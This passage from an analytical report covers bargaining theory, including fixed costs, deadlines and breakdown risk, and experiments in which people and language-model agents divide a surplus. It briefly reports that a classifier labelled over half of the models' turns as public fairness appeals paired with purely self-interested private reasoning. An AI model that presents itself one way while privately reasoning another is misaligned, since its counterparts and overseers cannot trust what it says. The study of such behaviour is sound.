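Binmore and colleagues report this general result from Rubinstein's 1982 paper. The agent with the lower cost gets everything if it proposes first, and everything except its own cost of one round if it doesn't. The size of the difference doesn't matter, so costs of 1.00 and 1.01 dollars lead to the same split as costs of 1 and 5 dollars.

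The split is this extreme because a fixed cost, unlike discounting, doesn't grow with an agent's share.

If both agents have the same cost per round, as could easily happen when they run on the same model at the same price, the game has many equilibria. The first proposer can get anything from the cost of one round up to the whole surplus. If that cost is at most a third of the surplus, some of these equilibria involve refused offers, and Binmore and colleagues point out that the resulting delays need not become negligible as rounds get very short. Two fully informed agents can therefore waste time in equilibrium even though bargaining costs them little.

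Some running costs, such as warehouse rent, accumulate by the second. The outcome then depends on the cost each agent incurs between refusing an offer and making its own, which is its cost per second times its reply time. If both sides pay the same rent per second, the slower agent has the higher cost per refusal and gets almost nothing. With discounting, the slower agent still got 9 percent when it took 10 seconds to reply and the other took 1.

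The smallest price increment matters here too. If prices are in whole cents and each agent's fee is less than a cent per round, an agent loses less by refusing an offer that is one cent too low than by accepting it. Any division can then be an equilibrium, as it was with interest alone.

### How people bargained under fixed costs

*Gaming with Fairness*, by Zwick and Mak, reviews experiments that suggest people do not ignore the prediction that a side with slightly lower costs gets everything. In one by Rapoport, Weg and Felsenthal (1990), pairs of participants divided 30 Israeli shekels by alternating offers with no limit on the number of rounds. In unequal pairs, each round cost one player 0.1 shekels and the other 2.5. Participants played games in which the lower-cost player moved first, games in which that player moved second, and games in which both players had costs of 2.5. A second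 experiment used costs of 0.2 and 3.0.

As they gained experience, the players with the lower cost generally got what the theory predicts. Zwick and Mak stress that individual games contained extreme demands and offers, so the result did not come from averaging moderate ones. They consider it strong support for the theory, and two later studies with similar designs gave similar results. Rapoport, Weg and Felsenthal themselves described the support as limited.

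People behaved quite differently when delay shrank the sum by a fraction. Weg and colleagues (1990) used a similar design with 60 shekels. The discount factors for the first and second mover were 0.9 and 0.5, 0.67 and 0.67, or 0.5 and 0.9. For these pairs, the theory predicts that the first mover gets 91, 60 and 18 percent of the sum. The average final offers to the first mover were in the reverse order, and a model of equal payoffs fitted the results much better than the theory did. These results are hard to reconcile with the experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which patience gave people bargaining power.

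Zwick and Mak conjecture that people exploit some sources of advantage more readily than others, and that they insist less on fairness when it costs them more. The designs also differ in how much the stronger player lost by refusing offers. A player with a cost of 0.1 shekels per refusal could refuse ten offers and lose only one shekel, whereas even a discount factor of 0.9 removes a tenth of the value at the first refusal. That difference may have made the stronger position more obvious to both players, though the experiments don't isolate its effect.

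Adding an option to quit weakened the fixed-cost result. Weg and Zwick (1994) had pairs of participants divide 20 dollars, with one player paying 0.10 dollars per round and the other 2.00 dollars, and included the option in half of the games. Quitting left both players with nothing except the costs they had already run up, so in theory the option should have made no difference. By participants' third game as first mover, first movers with the lower cost got at least 80 percent of the money in 59 percent of the games without the option and in none of the games with it. Players with the higher cost quit in only 4 of 108 games, so the presence of the option was enough to moderate the other side's demands.

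Software agents can usually quit too, but they may not respond to the option as people did, because a language model might simply calculate that quitting isn't worthwhile.

### When the faster agent also makes more offers

Strict turn-taking limits how much a fast agent can use its speed, because it has to wait for the other side after every offer. If either agent can post an offer as soon as it has one ready, the faster agent will propose more often.

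A simple model of this lets chance choose the proposer in each round. Agent 1 proposes with probability p and agent 2 with probability 1 − p, and both have the same discount factor δ. Let v be agent 1's expected share before chance has chosen. If agent 1 proposes, it offers agent 2 what waiting is worth, δ(1 − v), and keeps 1 − δ(1 − v). If agent 2 proposes, agent 1 gets δv. Therefore

v = p × (1 − δ(1 − v)) + (1 − p) × δv

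The pδv terms cancel, which leaves v(1 − δ) = p(1 − δ), so v = p. Agent 1's expected share equals its chance of proposing, whatever the common discount factor is. An agent that posts ten offers for every one from the other side can expect 10/11 of the surplus, or about 91 percent.

An agent with a tenth of the other's reply time got the same result under strict turns in step 1 of the bicycle example. If each agent's chance of proposing is inversely proportional to its reply time and the rounds are short, the two models match even for agents with different discount rates. Forcing agents to alternate doesn't remove the advantage of speed unless the platform also equalises the intervals between replies.

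### Evidence from markets and games with language models

Speed can also decide which agents get to bargain at all. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market in which AI assistants choose among services that send them proposals. The study separated the effect of a service's position in the search results from that of responding first. Search position had a relatively modest effect, but every model tested strongly favoured the first proposal it received. In a scenario about hiring a contractor, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 spread its choices most evenly, yet it still chose the first proposal 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent of the time. In other cases, the second and third proposals were often each chosen between 0 and 7 percent of the time.

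The study suggests that the assistants took the first acceptable offer instead of comparing offers, and warns that services might then compete on response time more than on price or quality. Speed helps for a different reason in the bargaining model, where a fast agent gets a better price because it loses little by refusing an offer. In the simulated market, a fast seller wins the customer because the assistant hardly considers other sellers, even if it loses nothing by waiting. The result therefore doesn't confirm the reply-time formula, and it concerns models from 2025 or earlier. But it means that a seller's agent that thinks for longer may lose the sale before it can make its better offer.

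Designers of bargaining agents already give up some quality for speed. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played a trading game in groups of three, with a language model available to advise them, comment on their plans or act for them. In simulations, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro performed slightly better than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it took more than 40 seconds to respond, and each proposal had a 60-second time limit. The researchers chose Flash, which took 10.55 seconds on average.

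Delay in this game carried no penalty until the time limit ran out, so the choice doesn't show that fast agents win better terms. The reply-time formula indicates how much speed would matter if every second of delay did carry a penalty. An agent with Flash's reply time of 10.55 seconds would get half of the surplus against an opponent with the same reply time and discount rate. An agent that took 40 seconds to reply would get about 21 percent against that opponent. The slower model would have to make the surplus about 2.4 times as large to leave its side equally well off, which is much more than a slight improvement in performance.

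Zhu and colleagues argue that even a ten-second wait put participants under pressure and led them to act on their own instead of using the model's advice or comments. An agent that acted for its user avoided this problem because nobody had to review its move. The usage figures don't clearly support this, though. In games with the advisor, 72 percent of participants used the model for at least one proposal, compared with 65 percent in games where it could act for them.

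## Adding a deadline that both agents know

A deadline gives one of the agents the last offer, whereas reply speed and running costs affect how much an agent loses by refusing an offer. In the two-round bicycle negotiation, the seller's agent had the last offer and got 90 of the 100 dollars, although both agents were equally patient. Backward induction also solves longer games, and in many of them the last offer still matters more than patience.

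### Counting back from the last round

Suppose the talks can last at most N rounds and both agents have the discount factor δ. Call the first proposer's share V(N). With only one round, the proposer keeps everything, so V(1) = 1. With more rounds, an agent that refuses the first offer becomes the first proposer in a game with N − 1 rounds. Refusing is therefore worth δ × V(N − 1) to it now. The first proposer offers exactly this much and keeps the rest:

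V(N) = 1 − δ × V(N − 1)

Substituting repeatedly gives 1 − δ + δ² − δ³ and so on, up to N terms, which add up to

V(N) = (1 − (−δ)^N) / (1 + δ)

Without a limit on the number of rounds, the first proposer gets 1/(1 + δ). With a limit of N rounds, the term (−δ)^N moves the share above or below this value, and it changes sign with every added round. If N is odd, the first proposer also makes the last offer and gets more than 1/(1 + δ). If N is even, the other agent makes the last offer and the first proposer gets less.

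The table gives the first proposer's share of the $100. These figures and the other bicycle figures in this section were calculated for this report. The last row uses the same recursion, but with each responder's own discount factor.

| Discount factors of first proposer and responder | Ten rounds | Eleven rounds | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 66.6 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 34.3 | 69.1 | 52.6 |
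| 0.99 and 0.99 | 4.8 | 95.2 | 50.3 |
| 0.95 and 0.9 | 37.5 | 83.1 | 69.0 |

Making the last offer is worth more when the agents are patient, because they lose less by waiting until the final round. Adding one more round makes almost no difference at δ = 0.5, but at δ = 0.99 it raises the first proposer's share from about 5 dollars to about 95. With δ = 0.99, the limit would have to be 390 rounds for that share to come within a dollar of its value without a limit. With δ = 0.9, 38 rounds would be enough.

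In the last row, the first proposer is the more patient agent and would get 69 dollars if the talks had no limit. With ten rounds it gets only 37.5 dollars, because the less patient agent makes the last offer. The more patient agent can still get the larger share if the discount factors are far enough apart, as in the earlier ten-round game with factors of 0.9 and 0.4.

Liang and Xu's experiment has an even number of rounds, so the agent that opens never makes the last offer. Rubinstein's formula would therefore overstate the opener's share in a test of two patient agents with a known surplus.

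Shortening the rounds removes the advantage of going first, but not the advantage of going last. Suppose the talks end after a fixed time T, and the agents can fit in more and more rounds before then. δ^N then stays at e^(−rT), where r is the common discount rate, and the share of the agent with the last offer tends to

(1 + e^(−rT)) / 2

If both agents lose 10 percent of the value per hour, that agent gets about 67 dollars when the deadline is ten hours away and 95 dollars when it is one hour away.

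### When one agent's deadline binds both

These calculations don't depend on whose deadline it is. Suppose the buyer's agent has authority to spend the colleague's money only until six o'clock, while the seller's agent could keep negotiating for weeks. If nobody else wants the bicycle and nobody else can agree to a deal for the colleague, the seller's agent can't gain anything after six either. The deadline therefore limits both agents, and the buyer's side is no weaker for having set it. The price depends on who makes the last offer before six.

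A rival buyer can raise the seller's average gain. Suppose the seller could sell to someone else after six for a gain of 30 dollars, and consider only the last round. If the buyer's agent makes the last offer, it must leave the seller 30 dollars instead of nothing. If the seller's agent makes it, the seller still gets all 100. When each agent is equally likely to make the last offer, the seller's average gain rises from 50 dollars to 65.

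The deadline may also bind the agent but not the person the agent represents. If the colleague can send another agent at seven with the same instructions, the sale can still go ahead, so six o'clock is not a deadline for either person.

The seller's agent must also know about the deadline. In the model in *Bargaining with Deadlines*, when deadlines are private, both agents wait and the one whose deadline comes first concedes everything.

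People often fail to see that a deadline known to both sides limits them both. *Bounded Awareness* (Bazerman and Chugh, 2005) describes experiments by the psychologist Don Moore in which a buyer and a seller both got nothing if they failed to agree. Moore imposed a publicly known deadline on one of them. It limited the other side just as much, but negotiators believed it put them at a disadvantage. According to the Harvard Program on Negotiation's *Famous Negotiations Cases*, even experienced negotiators predicted that a shared deadline would hurt them by forcing them to concede too early.

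In another of Moore's experiments, only one side had to pay for time spent negotiating. Moore gave that side the option of imposing a firm deadline, and most participants declined. Bazerman and Chugh consider this a mistake, because a deadline would have replaced a one-sided cost with a threat that both sides faced equally.

In the fixed-cost version of the bicycle negotiation, each further round cost the buyer's agent 1 dollar and the seller's agent 5, and with no limit on rounds the seller's agent got nothing when the buyer's agent opened. If both agents know that the talks end after ten rounds, the seller's agent makes the last offer and can take all 100 dollars in round 10. In round 9, the buyer's agent therefore has to offer it 95, which is 100 minus the seller's cost of waiting a round, and keeps 5. Every two rounds further back shift another 4 dollars to the buyer's agent, so in round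 1 it gets 21 and the seller's agent gets 79. With eleven rounds, however, the buyer's agent would make the last offer and the seller's agent would again get nothing. In this example, the agent with the higher waiting cost therefore has nothing to lose by setting a deadline, and much to gain if it can also make the last offer.

In *Myopic prediction, self-destructive secrecy, and the unexpected benefits of revealing final deadlines*, Moore (2004) argues against hiding a deadline. The Harvard Program on Negotiation gives two reasons why people who credibly announce a final deadline tend to do better. The two sides are less likely to run out of time by accident, and the other side concedes sooner once it knows it will gain nothing by stalling. Both reasons compare a known deadline with a secret one, so they don't imply that having a deadline is better than having none.

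This is less certain for a side in a weak position. *Effects of Revealing Final Deadlines on Negotiation Outcomes* reports an experiment that varied time pressure, knowledge of that pressure, and the quality of each side's alternatives to a deal. Negotiators benefited from revealing their deadlines whether their alternatives were good or bad. Gino and Moore (2008) also recommended revealing deadlines in *Why Negotiators Should Reveal Their Deadlines*. In a 2024 note on the origin of that article's data, Moore states that Gino conducted the study and collected and analyzed the data. An independent replication would make the result more convincing.

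A shared deadline doesn't guarantee equal terms either. During the 1998–99 NBA lockout, the owners announced that they would cancel the rest of the season unless they reached an agreement with the players by January 7. The two sides settled on January 6, after six months of talks, on terms that strongly favored the owners. The Harvard Program on Negotiation calls the date largely arbitrary and says it had force because the owners had publicly committed to it. Without that commitment, the players could have expected talks to continue on January 8, since both sides would still have had something to gain. Subgame perfection rules out a deadline as an empty threat if the side that set it could extend it and would want to.

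### A stop that may come at any moment

Talks can also end without warning. A constant breakdown risk λ that would leave both agents with nothing adds to each agent's discount rate, so the earlier solution still applies with r1 + λ and r2 + λ in place of r1 and r2. With equal reply times and very short rounds, agent 1's share tends to

(r2 + λ) / (r1 + r2 + 2λ)

Neither agent gains a last-offer advantage here, because neither knows which round will be the last. The chance that the talks end in the next minute is the same however long they have gone on, so the game keeps returning to the same position, as in Rubinstein's model.

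Take an impatient agent with a discount rate of 0.5 a year and a patient one with a rate of 0.05.

| Breakdown risk λ, per year | Average time until the talks end | Impatient agent's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No end | 9% |
| 0.05 | 20 years | 15% |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 35% |
| 5 | 73 days | 48% |
| 50 | About a week | 50% |

Without a risk of breakdown, the impatient agent discounts ten times as fast as the patient one. With a breakdown rate of λ = 5, their rates become 5.5 and 5.05, so the impatient agent discounts only 9 percent faster.

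The result depends on what each side has left after a breakdown. Suppose λ is far larger than both discount rates, and a breakdown leaves the bicycle's seller with a gain of 30 dollars from another buyer and the colleague with nothing. Then only 70 dollars are at risk. The agents split those about evenly, so the seller gets about 65 dollars in total. The seller's share includes the full 30 dollars because a breakdown happens whether the agent wants it or not, whereas an agent has to choose an outside option over a deal.

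The formula also assumes that the risk stays constant. If both agents know that a server will shut down sometime this week, but not when, the risk grows as the week goes on. Near the end, their negotiation resembles a game with a fixed deadline more than one with a constant risk.

### Why people settle at the last minute

In the theory so far, agents with a known deadline settle in the first round because they can both work out what would happen later, but people often wait. *Bargaining under a deadline* (Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth, 2003) cites a sample of civil court cases in which 70 percent settled in the last 30 days before trial and 13 percent on the day of the trial. Economists call this clustering the deadline effect. Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker (1988) studied it in the laboratory and, according to Gneezy and colleagues, found that late agreement persisted across bargaining conditions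 far more reliably than other features of the outcome.

One experiment tested whether people use a deadline so that they can make the last offer. A proposer and a responder had 25 tokens to divide, each worth five cents. After a refusal, the proposer could raise the offer by at least one token or end the talks, which left both with nothing. The responder could never make an offer, and any deal had to give each player at least one token.

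Without a deadline, the responder should in theory get 24 of the 25 tokens. It can refuse any smaller offer, because the proposer would always rather add a token than get nothing. With a deadline, the proposer can wait until the last second and offer a single token, which the responder should accept. Adding a deadline should therefore move 23 tokens from the responder to the proposer.

The researchers ran the game with 96 people, mostly students, who each played 25 times with changing partners. The average accepted offer was 13.34 tokens without a deadline, 11.48 with a three-minute deadline and 10.52 with a one-minute deadline. The deadline moved the split in the predicted direction, but by two or three tokens instead of 23. Players also tended to agree shortly before the deadline, as expected if proposers were waiting to make a final offer.

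Part of the gap arose because proposers without a deadline sometimes walked away, contrary to the theory. They ended the talks after 25 of the 128 refusals of an offer of 13. A responder who turned down 13 in the hope of 14 could therefore expect only 11.27 tokens, so accepting 13 was sensible against these opponents.

Deadlines also made pairs less likely to reach a deal. Without a deadline, 262 of 300 games ended in agreement. The groups with a deadline played 450 games per condition and reached 359 agreements with three minutes and 351 with one minute, so the failure rate rose from about 13 percent to 20 and 22 percent. If we count failures as zero, the one-minute deadline raised the proposers' average from roughly 10.2 to 11.3 tokens per game and lowered the responders' from 11.7 to 8.2, so the proposers gained about a third of what the responders lost.

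*The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* (1998), a meta-analysis, found that negotiators conceded more and were more likely to reach agreement under high time pressure than under low time pressure. Time pressure affected their strategy less when the opponent was inflexible. Gneezy and colleagues reached a different conclusion about failures, perhaps because they compared a deadline with no deadline in a game where one side could profit from waiting, while the meta-analysis covers several forms of time pressure.

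The proposer's advantage grew in a version with two responders, where the proposer could abandon the first and start again with the second. The average accepted offer was 10.60 tokens without a deadline and 8.45 with a three-minute one. In the last five games with the deadline, the average fell to 7.07.

In that experiment, the rules decided who could make the last offer. When both agents can make offers, they have to compete to make the last one. *Bargaining with Deadlines and Imperfect Player Control* (Ma and Manove, 1993) models this competition. An agent can delay its offer on purpose but can't fully control when the offer arrives, because each message takes a random amount of time.

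Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a message takes between 0 and 10 seconds to arrive, with every delay equally likely. An agent that sends its final demand ten seconds before the deadline knows it will arrive in time. But if the demand arrives with six seconds left, a counteroffer has a 60 percent chance of arriving before the deadline, so the other agent may well refuse. An agent that sends its demand two seconds before the deadline leaves almost no time for a counteroffer, but the demand itself has only a 20 percent chance of arriving in time.

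In Ma and Manove's equilibrium, the players wait at first, then make and reject offers, and usually agree late. They sometimes miss the deadline, even though a deal would have benefited both. The expected split is close to even, which fits the example, where neither agent can be sure of making the last offer. The model explains late agreement, rejected offers and moderate splits together, without assuming that anyone cares about fairness or misunderstands the game.

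The random delay resembles the varying time a language model takes to respond, though the equilibrium treats both sides alike. If reply times are fixed and unequal, a deadline set by the clock could favor the faster agent. Suppose the buyer's agent needs 1 second to make a counteroffer and the seller's agent needs 10. Any offer that reaches the seller's agent with less than 10 seconds left is final, because the seller's agent has no time to counter it. An offer from the seller's agent is final only if it arrives in the last second. Whether language models would use this advantage depends on how they handle time limits.

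*Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines* (Fanning, 2016) explains late deals by reputation. Some negotiators are obstinate, and rational ones imitate them because the other side can't tell the difference. If nobody knows exactly when the deadline will arrive, both may hold out and risk missing it. The paper also shows that when obstinate negotiators are extremely rare and stick to fixed demands, the outcome approaches the Nash solution however impatient the two sides are. A slight doubt about whether the opponent is obstinate can therefore remove the effect of patience that Rubinstein's formula predicts.

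### Telling which kind of deadline one faces

Which calculation applies depends on what each side could still get if the deadline passed without a deal, and on whether both sides knew it was coming. The word "deadline" in an agent's instructions isn't enough to establish either.

| What happens if the moment passes | Bicycle example | How to calculate the split |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides get nothing, and both knew the time | The buyer leaves the country at six, and nobody else wants the bicycle | Find out who makes the last offer and count back |
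| Both sides get nothing, but nobody knew the time | The platform may fail at any moment | Add λ to both discount rates |
| The deal is still possible but costs one side more | The seller starts paying for storage at six | Add the cost to that side's later rounds |
| One side has another partner | A second buyer is available tomorrow | Replace that side's zero with what the other deal would bring |
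| Someone else can finish the same deal | The buyer switches to a new agent at six | Continue the game, since the buyer has no deadline |

If either side can postpone the deadline, the test has to include that option. A six o'clock deadline in a prompt isn't binding if the agent's owner would extend it for a good offer that arrived a minute late.

Real cases may fit more than one row. Esade's *Tik tok tactics* uses the sale of a home to show that deadlines affect both parties. The buyer's favorable mortgage terms were about to expire. After that, the buyer might have had to look for something cheaper, and the sellers might have had to accept a lower offer from someone else, but neither would have been left with nothing. If the bicycle's seller could still gain 30 dollars elsewhere after the deadline and the buyer 20, only the remaining 50 would depend on who made the last offer. The seller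 would get 80 dollars by making that offer and 30 by receiving it.

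## Checking whether language models divide the surplus by patience

In Rubinstein's formula, a bargainer's share rises with their patience, but real bargainers may not follow it. Language models learned to bargain largely from what people wrote, so evidence on how people bargain is a natural baseline for them.

### People whose money arrives late

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 348 students at the University of California, Irvine, bargained in pairs over 50 dollars, represented by 500 tokens. In the main version, each refusal delayed one player's payment by a week and the other's by a month, and both players knew this. Each refusal also had a 25 percent chance of ending the game and leaving both players with nothing. The students played ten games with changing partners, and the researchers paid each student for one game picked at random.

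Players with the weekly delay asked for more in their opening proposals than players with the monthly delay. The difference was statistically significant in the first five games and larger in the last five, but it was small in tokens. About half of all opening proposals were equal splits, and more than 95 percent of proposers asked for between 250 and 310 tokens.

The formula predicts a small difference here too, because both players faced the same breakdown risk. Suppose waiting a week reduces a payment's value by 1 percent and waiting a month reduces it by 4 percent. With the 25 percent risk included, the discount factors are 0.7425 and 0.72, and the formula gives a weekly player 301 tokens as first proposer and a monthly player 277. If neither player minded waiting, the first proposer would ask for 286. The experiment therefore confirms the direction of the effect, but its design made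 a large effect very unlikely.

In a second version, every payment came a week later than in the first, even for immediate deals. The weekly players' advantage shrank and was no longer statistically significant. In a third version, each refusal delayed both players' payments by a week, but one player always had to wait an extra week and asked for more. Kim and colleagues attribute both results to present bias, which the players seem to expect in their opponents. A prompt with a constant discount factor can't capture this effect, because it discounts a week's delay by the same proportion whether the delay comes now or later.

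An earlier experiment by Manzini (2001) led to the opposite conclusion. As Kim and colleagues describe it, Manzini first measured how much each participant would pay to avoid a one-month delay of a prize. Pairs then received information about these amounts and played a single two-round game, in which a deal in the second round paid out a month later than a deal in the first. As in the two-round bicycle negotiation, the opening offer should depend on the responder's patience. But the offers did not correlate significantly with the amounts, and Manzini concluded that time preferences don't matter in bargaining.

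One of the two experiments measured participants' patience, while Kim and colleagues assigned delays at random. Measured patience may be correlated with a taste for fairness, caution about risk or skill at reasoning backwards, and any of these could hide its effect on offers. Random assignment avoids this problem. When Kim and colleagues also measured the natural patience of some of their participants, they too found no robust link between it and how those people bargained, but offers did respond to the delay that both players had been told about.

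A discount factor in a prompt resembles such an assigned delay, but the agent has to calculate with it, and people have often done this badly. Zwick, Rapoport and Howard (1992) let pairs bargain over a fixed sum with a known chance of breakdown after each refusal. The average opening demand was the same whether that chance was one in ten or five in six, although under the formula the first proposer should get 53 percent in the first case and 86 percent in the second. Binmore, Swierzbinski and Tomlinson (2007) found some support for the theory, but only after participants had trained at length against a robot with a fixed strategy. By contrast, Manzini found that offers followed the cost of refusal more closely in two versions where the sum itself shrank.

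### An early test with one model

Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, had two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra bargain over a single item, with the seller making the first offer. In one set of games, each agent knew both the seller's lowest acceptable price and the buyer's highest. The prompts described an agent either as patient or as busy and keen to close the deal quickly, but gave no discount factors.

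If the formula holds, the seller's share of the surplus depends only on the two discount factors, not on the size of the surplus. Deng and colleagues kept the buyer's limit fixed, varied the seller's, and found that the seller's share stayed roughly constant. They also found that the seller gained from making the first offer, as the theory predicts. They then calculated the discount factor that would have produced the observed prices, and it was lower with the busy prompts.

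These results fit the formula but are a weak test of it, because an agent that always aims slightly above the middle would also get a constant share. The implied discount factor isn't independent evidence either, since it is calculated from that share. If both agents are equally patient and the opening seller gets 55 percent, the implied factor is 0.82, however the agents arrived at the price. The busy prompt also included an instruction to close quickly "even if that means settling for a slightly lower price". An agent that just follows this instruction will accept less without weighing what it would lose by bargaining for another round.

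When neither agent knew the other's limit, the formula made no prediction, but the price still ended up close to the midpoint, off by about 9 percent of the surplus.

### Nine models and four pairs of discount factors

Liang and Xu ran a stricter test by stating the discount factors in advance. Their 9,840 negotiations involved nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the main block of 2,160, each model bargained against a copy of itself, 60 times for each pair of discount factors. They compared the results with an equilibrium of the same game, in which only the buyer knows whether demand for the product is high or low.

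The last column of the table is not from the paper. Its values come from applying the backward calculation for a known deadline to a ten-round game, as if both sides knew the demand, and averaging over which side makes the first offer.

| Discount factors, buyer and seller | Average rounds to agreement | Buyer's share, models | Buyer's share, benchmark | Buyer's share, formula with ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
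| 0.9 and 0.9 | 3.39 | 51.5% | 51.3% | 50.0% |
| 0.7 and 0.9 | 3.09 | 51.3% | 25.0% | 25.7% |
| 0.4 and 0.9 | 2.63 | 40.2% | 13.1% | 11.2% |
| 0.9 and 0.4 | 2.82 | 70.9% | 91.4% | 88.8% |

A large difference in patience moved the split in the predicted direction, but by much less than predicted. When the impatient side changed from the buyer to the seller, the buyer's share should have risen by 78 points, but it rose by 31. A moderate difference had no visible effect. Lowering the buyer's discount factor from 0.9 to 0.7 should have halved the buyer's share, but reduced it by only 0.2 points.

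Always predicting an even split, regardless of patience, would have given a mean error of about 8 points across the four averages, compared with about 19 for the benchmark.

Liang and Xu describe this as a general compression towards equal division, but the averages combine models that behaved very differently. With discount factors of 0.4 for the buyer and 0.9 for the seller, buyers got 23 percent when both agents were OpenAI models, 29 percent when both were Google's Gemini models, and 68 percent when both were Alibaba's Qwen models. The first two figures are not very far from the benchmark's 13 percent, but a pull towards equality can't explain the Qwen buyers' 68 percent. Qwen buyers also got 70 percent when both sides were equally patient, so bargaining between these models seems to favor the buyer whatever the discount factors are.

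OpenAI's models lean the other way. Their buyers got 32 percent under equal patience and 63 percent when their benchmark share was 91 percent. The 29 percent looks like a simple pull towards the middle only for Gemini, whose buyers got 51 percent under equal patience.

#### The ten-round limit

Liang and Xu build their benchmark from formulas for unlimited rounds, although the prompts set a ten-round limit. This hardly affects the averages in the table. The buyer and the seller each opened half of the games, so the advantage of making the last offer mostly cancels out.

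The ten-round limit reverses the predicted effect of opening. Averaged over the four pairs, the benchmark gives the buyer 47 percent when it opens and 43 percent when it responds, while the ten-round formula gives it 42 percent for opening and 46 percent for responding. The models' buyers got 54 percent when they opened and 53 percent when they responded. Opening made almost no difference, but the two predictions are too close to tell which one fits this result worse. The games with 0.9 on both sides would be a better test, since the ten-round formula gives the buyer 34 percent there for opening and 66 percent for responding.

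The prompts also stated that "the proposer gets a larger share of surplus than the responder". This is often wrong. An agent with a discount factor of 0.4 that proposes to one with 0.9 should keep only 16 percent of the surplus. If the agents believed the sentence, it could have encouraged an impatient agent to hold out for more than its position justified, so some of the pull towards the middle might come from the prompt.

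#### A larger surplus

Liang and Xu also repeated the main experiment with OpenAI's three models at twice the retail price, which made the surplus much larger. As in Deng and colleagues' test, the shares shouldn't have changed. For GPT-5.2, the strongest of the three, the buyer's share rose from 38 to 41 percent, which could be due to chance. For the older GPT-4o-mini, it rose from 40 to 67 percent.

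GPT-5.2 therefore passes the constant-share test, even though its buyers got only 39 percent of the surplus when both sides had a discount factor of 0.9. Because a constant share can differ from the one the formula predicts, Deng and colleagues' finding doesn't establish that Gemini 1.0 Ultra followed the formula.

### How much of the variation patience explains

Liang and Xu analyze four factors that might affect the buyer's share: patience (measured by the pair of discount factors), the model's capability tier, the level of demand and who opens. Together, these explain only 15.4 percent of the variation between deals. Liang and Xu call patience the strongest single driver of the split because it alone explains 13.8 percent, which is 90 percent of the explained variation.

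The shares also varied widely between deals with the same discount factors, with a standard deviation of 30 to 37 points, so an average of 40 percent is a poor guide to what a single buyer will get. The students' demands in Kim and colleagues' experiment varied much less, and nearly all were between 50 and 62 percent.

The four factors do not include the company that developed the model, although the average buyer's share ranged from 40 percent for OpenAI's models to 70 percent for Alibaba's. A rough calculation from the published averages and the overall standard deviation suggests that differences among the nine models account for about 20 percent of the variation across all agreed deals, and differences among the four pairs of discount factors for about 10 percent. (The second figure differs from 13.8 percent because Liang and Xu left out deals in which one side agreed to a loss.) By this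 estimate, knowing the model would help more in predicting a split than knowing the discount factors.

This makes the experiment easier to reconcile with *Project Deal*, Anthropic's market among its employees. Liang and Xu report that more capable Claude agents there sold at higher prices and bought at lower prices than weaker agents did. They found the same pattern within one company's models. GPT-5.2 got 52 percent of the surplus when it bought from the smaller GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini got 35 percent when it was the buyer.

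The 17-point swing is smaller than the effect of patience on the same OpenAI models, whose buyers got about 67 percent when only the seller was impatient and 26 percent when only the buyer was. But those figures come from the widest difference in patience in the experiment. A change from 0.9 to 0.7 had almost no effect on the average buyer, and many real differences between two firms may be of that size. In those cases, the choice of model can matter more than the instructions.

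Capability doesn't predict the winner when the models come from different companies. Liang and Xu paired each company's strongest model with the others', as both buyer and seller. Gemini-3-Pro got 67 percent as a buyer and 48 percent as a seller, and GPT-5.2 got 55 and 43 percent. Qwen3-Max is in the same capability tier but got only 27 percent as a seller. Its buyers had got 91 percent in the main block, but they were facing Qwen3-Max sellers.

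Gemini-3-Pro was the most successful of these three models and also the furthest from the theory. As a buyer, it got about 21 points more than the benchmark on average, compared with 9 or 10 for GPT-5.2. It opened with demands for 82 to 92 percent of the surplus and discussed the difference in patience in its reasoning. In the benchmark equilibrium, the responder refuses any opening demand that leaves it less than it could get by waiting, so making such a demand is a mistake. It can still benefit the proposer against opponents that make soft counteroffers.

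### What the extra rounds cost

The agents reached a deal in 98.9 percent of the main negotiations, but they needed 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the benchmark. The benchmark exceeds one round only because a seller that opens doesn't know the demand, so a buyer with low demand refuses the first offer and makes a counteroffer. When the buyer opens, there should be no delay.

Games that the buyer opened lasted 2.97 rounds on average and games that the seller opened lasted 2.99, so private information explains little of the models' delay. When both sides had a discount factor of 0.9, only 8.5 percent of games ended in the first round. The students in Kim and colleagues' study accepted about three quarters of opening proposals, but they had a stronger reason to accept because a refusal could end the game.

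Delay made the agents' shares worth less. With discount factors of 0.4 for the buyer and 0.9 for the seller, the two payoffs, discounted back to the first round, added up to 61 percent of the largest possible surplus. If the split didn't depend on when the agents agreed, about 48 of those points went to the seller and 13 to the buyer. The buyer also gets about 13 points in the benchmark, from a smaller share but without the long wait, so its larger share was worth no more to it. The patient seller got 48 points, compared with more than 80 in the benchmark.

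In the same calculation for a patient buyer and an impatient seller, the seller gets about 9 points, again close to the benchmark. The seemingly more equal division is mostly a loss for the patient side under the agents' own scoring rule.

More reasoning effort shortened the talks but didn't change the split much. Liang and Xu ran GPT-5.2 at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The average number of rounds fell from 2.95 to 2.68 to 2.53, while the buyer's share was 41, 38 and 37 percent, differences that could be due to chance. If the model missed the benchmark only because it didn't think long enough, more effort should have brought the buyer's share closer to the benchmark average of about 45 percent. Instead, the share moved slightly further away.

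The differences between companies also remained when the agents exchanged only numerical offers, so the wording of the arguments can't be their only source. The buyer's average share was 54 percent with messages and 55 percent without, but individual models shifted in both directions. Without messages, the buyer's share rose from 40 to 64 percent for GPT-4o-mini and from 42 to 51 percent for GPT-5-mini, but fell from 51 to 46 percent for Gemini-3-Flash and from 54 to 50 percent for Gemini-3-Pro. GPT-4o-mini, which shifted the most, also agreed to loss-making terms in 36 percent of its deals in the main block, despite an instruction to refuse them. A formula based on each side's best response is unlikely to predict the result for an agent that miscalculates its own profit so often.

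The models may still prefer deals that look fair. GPT-5.2 often referred to fair splits and covering costs in its private reasoning. But talk of fairness isn't good evidence of fair intentions. Liang and Xu used a language model to classify every turn, and it labeled 56 percent of them as combining a public appeal to fairness with purely self-interested private reasoning. They treat these labels as exploratory because no people checked them.

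### When the prompt and the real cost of delay differ

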